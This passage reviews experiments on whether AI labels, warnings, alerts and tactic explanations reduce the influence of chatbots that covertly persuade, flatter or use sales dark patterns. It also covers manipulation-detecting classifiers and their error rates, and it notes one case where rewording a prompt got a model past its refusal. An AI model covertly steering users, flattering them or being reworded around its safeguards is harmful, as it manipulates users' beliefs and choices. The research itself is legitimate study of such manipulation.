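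Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group a more revealing notice before the chat. It included the AI label, the policy the chatbot would promote and a statement that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion. It also included the chatbot's actual instructions, among them the one to hide this goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

People who saw this notice agreed more strongly that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported arguing more in their heads, but not feeling angrier. The chatbot and its instructions were the same in every group, so the chatbot had less influence on the people who felt more manipulated. A company that added such a notice could get more complaints while doing less harm.

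Disclosing an aim does not always work so well. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which a randomly chosen fifth of the products were sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted those products, 61.2% of people chose one. Other participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on them, but 55.5% still chose one. With roughly 400 people in each group, chance could explain the difference. A shopper who distrusts the chatbot still has to choose something, and its descriptions may be the most convenient information available.

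The warnings about biased writing assistants, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested, also failed to reduce the assistants' influence.

### Alerts and explanations during the conversation

A notice can also point to a specific suspicious reply. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) placed an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate language model checked each exchange for five dark patterns. When it detected one, the dog barked and a message named the suspected pattern. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use ten dark patterns.

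People without the dog followed 71.7% of the suggestions that came with a dark pattern, while those who received alerts they could dismiss followed 53.7%. In one choice, half of the people without the dog picked a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts.

People who had to write a reply to each alert before continuing followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which did not differ reliably from either of the other two groups. The researchers had expected this requirement to produce a stronger effect. Two more groups learned about dark patterns beforehand and followed about 60%. With only 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to establish which design is best.

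The dismissible alerts changed participants' choices without increasing their reported awareness. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% flagged none of the scripted dark patterns, and the groups later gave similar ratings for how present such patterns had been. Some people may have seen no point in flagging a message that an alert had already marked, but that would not explain the similar ratings.

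DISARM, the system that Smith and colleagues built, gives users a fuller explanation. After the third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure it has just used. After that, small tags mark manipulative replies. Clicking a tag highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it might work on the reader and the hidden incentive. A summary shows the count for the whole conversation.

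In an experiment with 488 people, DISARM's warnings cut the average belief shift from 15.3 points to 3.3. They also lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, and raised ratings of how biased its advice was from 4.30 to 5.55. People's confidence in their own answers rose by about 11 points with or without the warnings.

DISARM users confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They disputed what it had said in 28% and showed no resistance in about 40%. People whose messages showed less resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

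### Why the results differ

| Notice | People | Effect on perception | Effect on belief or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a message (Gallegos and colleagues) | 1,601 | Most believed the label | None detected |
| AI label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 1,500 in three groups | No increase in perceived manipulation | Practically none |
| Sycophancy warning (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 2,610 | Slightly less trust and perceived objectivity | No reliable change |
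| General persuasion warning (Orchinik and Rand) | 3,208 | No reliable change in trust in AI | About 46% less attitude change |
| Aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 1,500 in three groups | More perceived manipulation | About half as much attitude change |
| Dismissible alerts (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | 150 in five groups | No detectable increase in awareness | 54% of steered suggestions followed, against 72% |
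| Explanations of each tactic (Smith and colleagues) | 488 | Much less trust, more perceived bias | 78% less belief shift |

*Specific* warnings help when they tell people something they don't already know. Participants knew they were talking with an AI, but may not have considered that someone had told it to persuade them. This fits the theory of persuasion knowledge. But more detail doesn't always help, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as one that disclosed the chatbot's position.

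The evidence that timing matters is weaker. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though people read it before the conversation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues could not show that alerts were better than advance briefings. DISARM appeared mid-conversation, but it also named the tactics, explained them and revealed the incentive. Smith and colleagues tested all these features together, so their separate effects are unknown.

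What the chatbot influences may matter more. People can question a persuasive chatbot's claims about the outside world, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports the user's self-image. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making users feel understood and cared for, a feeling their warnings did not change. They also cite earlier research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

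Another possible explanation is the side the chatbot takes. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, it mostly argued against people's views, so anyone who distrusted it and kept their old opinion counted as protected. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so a user who distrusts it and keeps her own opinion may still think she was in the right. A warning that only made people stick to their first opinion would therefore seem to work against political persuasion but not against sycophancy.

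Researchers could test this by putting the same warning on a chatbot that agrees with some people and disagrees with others about the same subject. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data could provide a first check, because their chatbot promoted its assigned policy whether or not the participant already supported it.

Some of the apparent protection may also be reluctance to admit being influenced, since people who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may not want to report that it did. This reluctance is less likely to distort choices than opinion ratings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured choices, and one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments included a decision about where to donate money.

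### Do warnings weaken good advice?

Smith and colleagues tested DISARM only on a manipulative chatbot, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. They could not tell whether users had become better at recognising manipulation or just more distrustful. A useful warning should reduce the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) measured both effects, in only 36 Estonian high school students. The students solved maths puzzles with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, some students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, while others read only a short introduction.

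| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct recommendations | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Followed wrong recommendations | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

Students who read the full text followed both correct and incorrect advice less often, but only the drop for correct advice was statistically reliable. The smaller difference in the last row suggests that they became more cautious without getting better at telling good advice from bad, though the sample is too small to be sure.

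In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on logic questions and on how many beans were in a jar. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left out the direct answer. These designs reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people judge better when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions.

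TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a university news item, describes a study of image classification by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Telling people to be sceptical hardly affected how they used AI advice and tended to make their performance worse. People trusted the advice less as it got worse, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved.

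Warnings about a chatbot can also weaken honest persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to change these beliefs while staying truthful. Some participants first saw a message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest version of the message reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. These participants also wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped engaging.

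Good arguments from a chatbot can still persuade people who have little trust in AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that conversations with an AI substantially reduced conspiracy beliefs even among those who trusted AI less than average. The reduction was 10.7 points at one standard deviation below average trust. But people who already distrust AI may react differently from people who have just read a warning.

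Orchinik and Rand found that their warning hardly changed trust in AI, but they did not test it on accurate corrections, so it is unclear whether good advice kept its influence. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot, each with or without the warning.

Longer teaching might work better than a short notice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy programme improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but managing that use is a different skill from noticing a hidden sales instruction.

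### Who writes the warning?

DISARM had access to the chatbot's tactics because the researchers made the chatbot plan them before each reply. An outside company could not see such a plan and would have to infer the tactics from the conversation.

Smith and colleagues tried this and found it unreliable. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and they measured agreement using *kappa*, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two people, and only 0.01 to 0.11 between their labels and a language model's.

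AI Watchdog's classifier did better at an easier task. It looked for five broad patterns that the researchers had written into the conversations, and it matched their script on about 80% of replies. In the group with dismissible alerts, it missed on average 1.3 of the ten scripted instances and raised 4.1 alerts on other replies. About a third of the alerts were probably false alarms, because human judges found dark patterns in only about 2% of the unscripted replies they checked. In ordinary conversations, where manipulation is likely to be rarer, false alarms could make up a much larger share of alerts.

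The company behind a chatbot knows its own aims but may not want to disclose them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport its aims.

Even an honest company can only disclose an aim it knows about. If training has unintentionally made a chatbot sycophantic, there may be no instruction to show users. The company would have to test the chatbot's behaviour before it could write an accurate warning.

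Any warning may also become less effective as people get used to it. Smith and colleagues add that a tool like DISARM could make a manipulative chatbot seem safe to keep using, when the user might be better off stopping.

### What disclosure laws require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their AI label to follow this rule. Their results suggest that the rule will do little to reduce persuasion when people already recognise a chatbot, though it can protect those who would mistake the chatbot for a human.

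Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and a New York bill on AI companions for minors as examples of legislation that considers warning labels. They say recent proposals about social uses of AI focus on plain AI disclosure. In their experiment, a plain disclosure label had no detectable effect on perception or influence.

The EU requires more of political advertisers, who must identify their advertisements as political, name the sponsors, and explain how they use any personal data to target people. These rules do not cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose them as a model. Under a similar rule, Dana would learn about the commission as well as the fact that she was talking with software.

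### Changing the chatbot instead

If Dana's company removed the sales instruction, she would not have to spot its effects. Disclosure makes more sense for influence that is legitimate when users know about it, such as a campaign arguing for a policy. If users can't easily correct for the influence even after a warning, as may be true of sycophancy, it makes more sense to change the chatbot.

Changing a chatbot can reduce its influence at least as much as some warnings do. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories less than half as much when it had to argue accurately. The chatbot could still debunk false theories under this restriction, whereas a general warning might weaken its corrections too.

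A change in wording can be enough to get past a model's safeguards. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for one version of a flat tax in five of ten trials. After they softened the wording about its cost to people on low incomes, the model argued for it in all ten.

To reduce sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could present several perspectives or ask questions before taking the user's side. Smith and colleagues propose that when a user objects to being steered, the chatbot should drop its hidden aim, offer competing views or hand the conversation to another system. In both approaches, the chatbot does some of the work that warnings leave to the user.

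A chatbot that disagrees may need to do so plainly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how people interpreted different responses to false statements. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably corrected their beliefs. They rated about 29% of the false statements as inaccurate after indirect pushback, compared with 44% to 47% after explicit refutation. Chinese speakers showed a different pattern, so the best wording may depend on the language. Users may also like a chatbot less when it disagrees plainly, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred replies that took their side.
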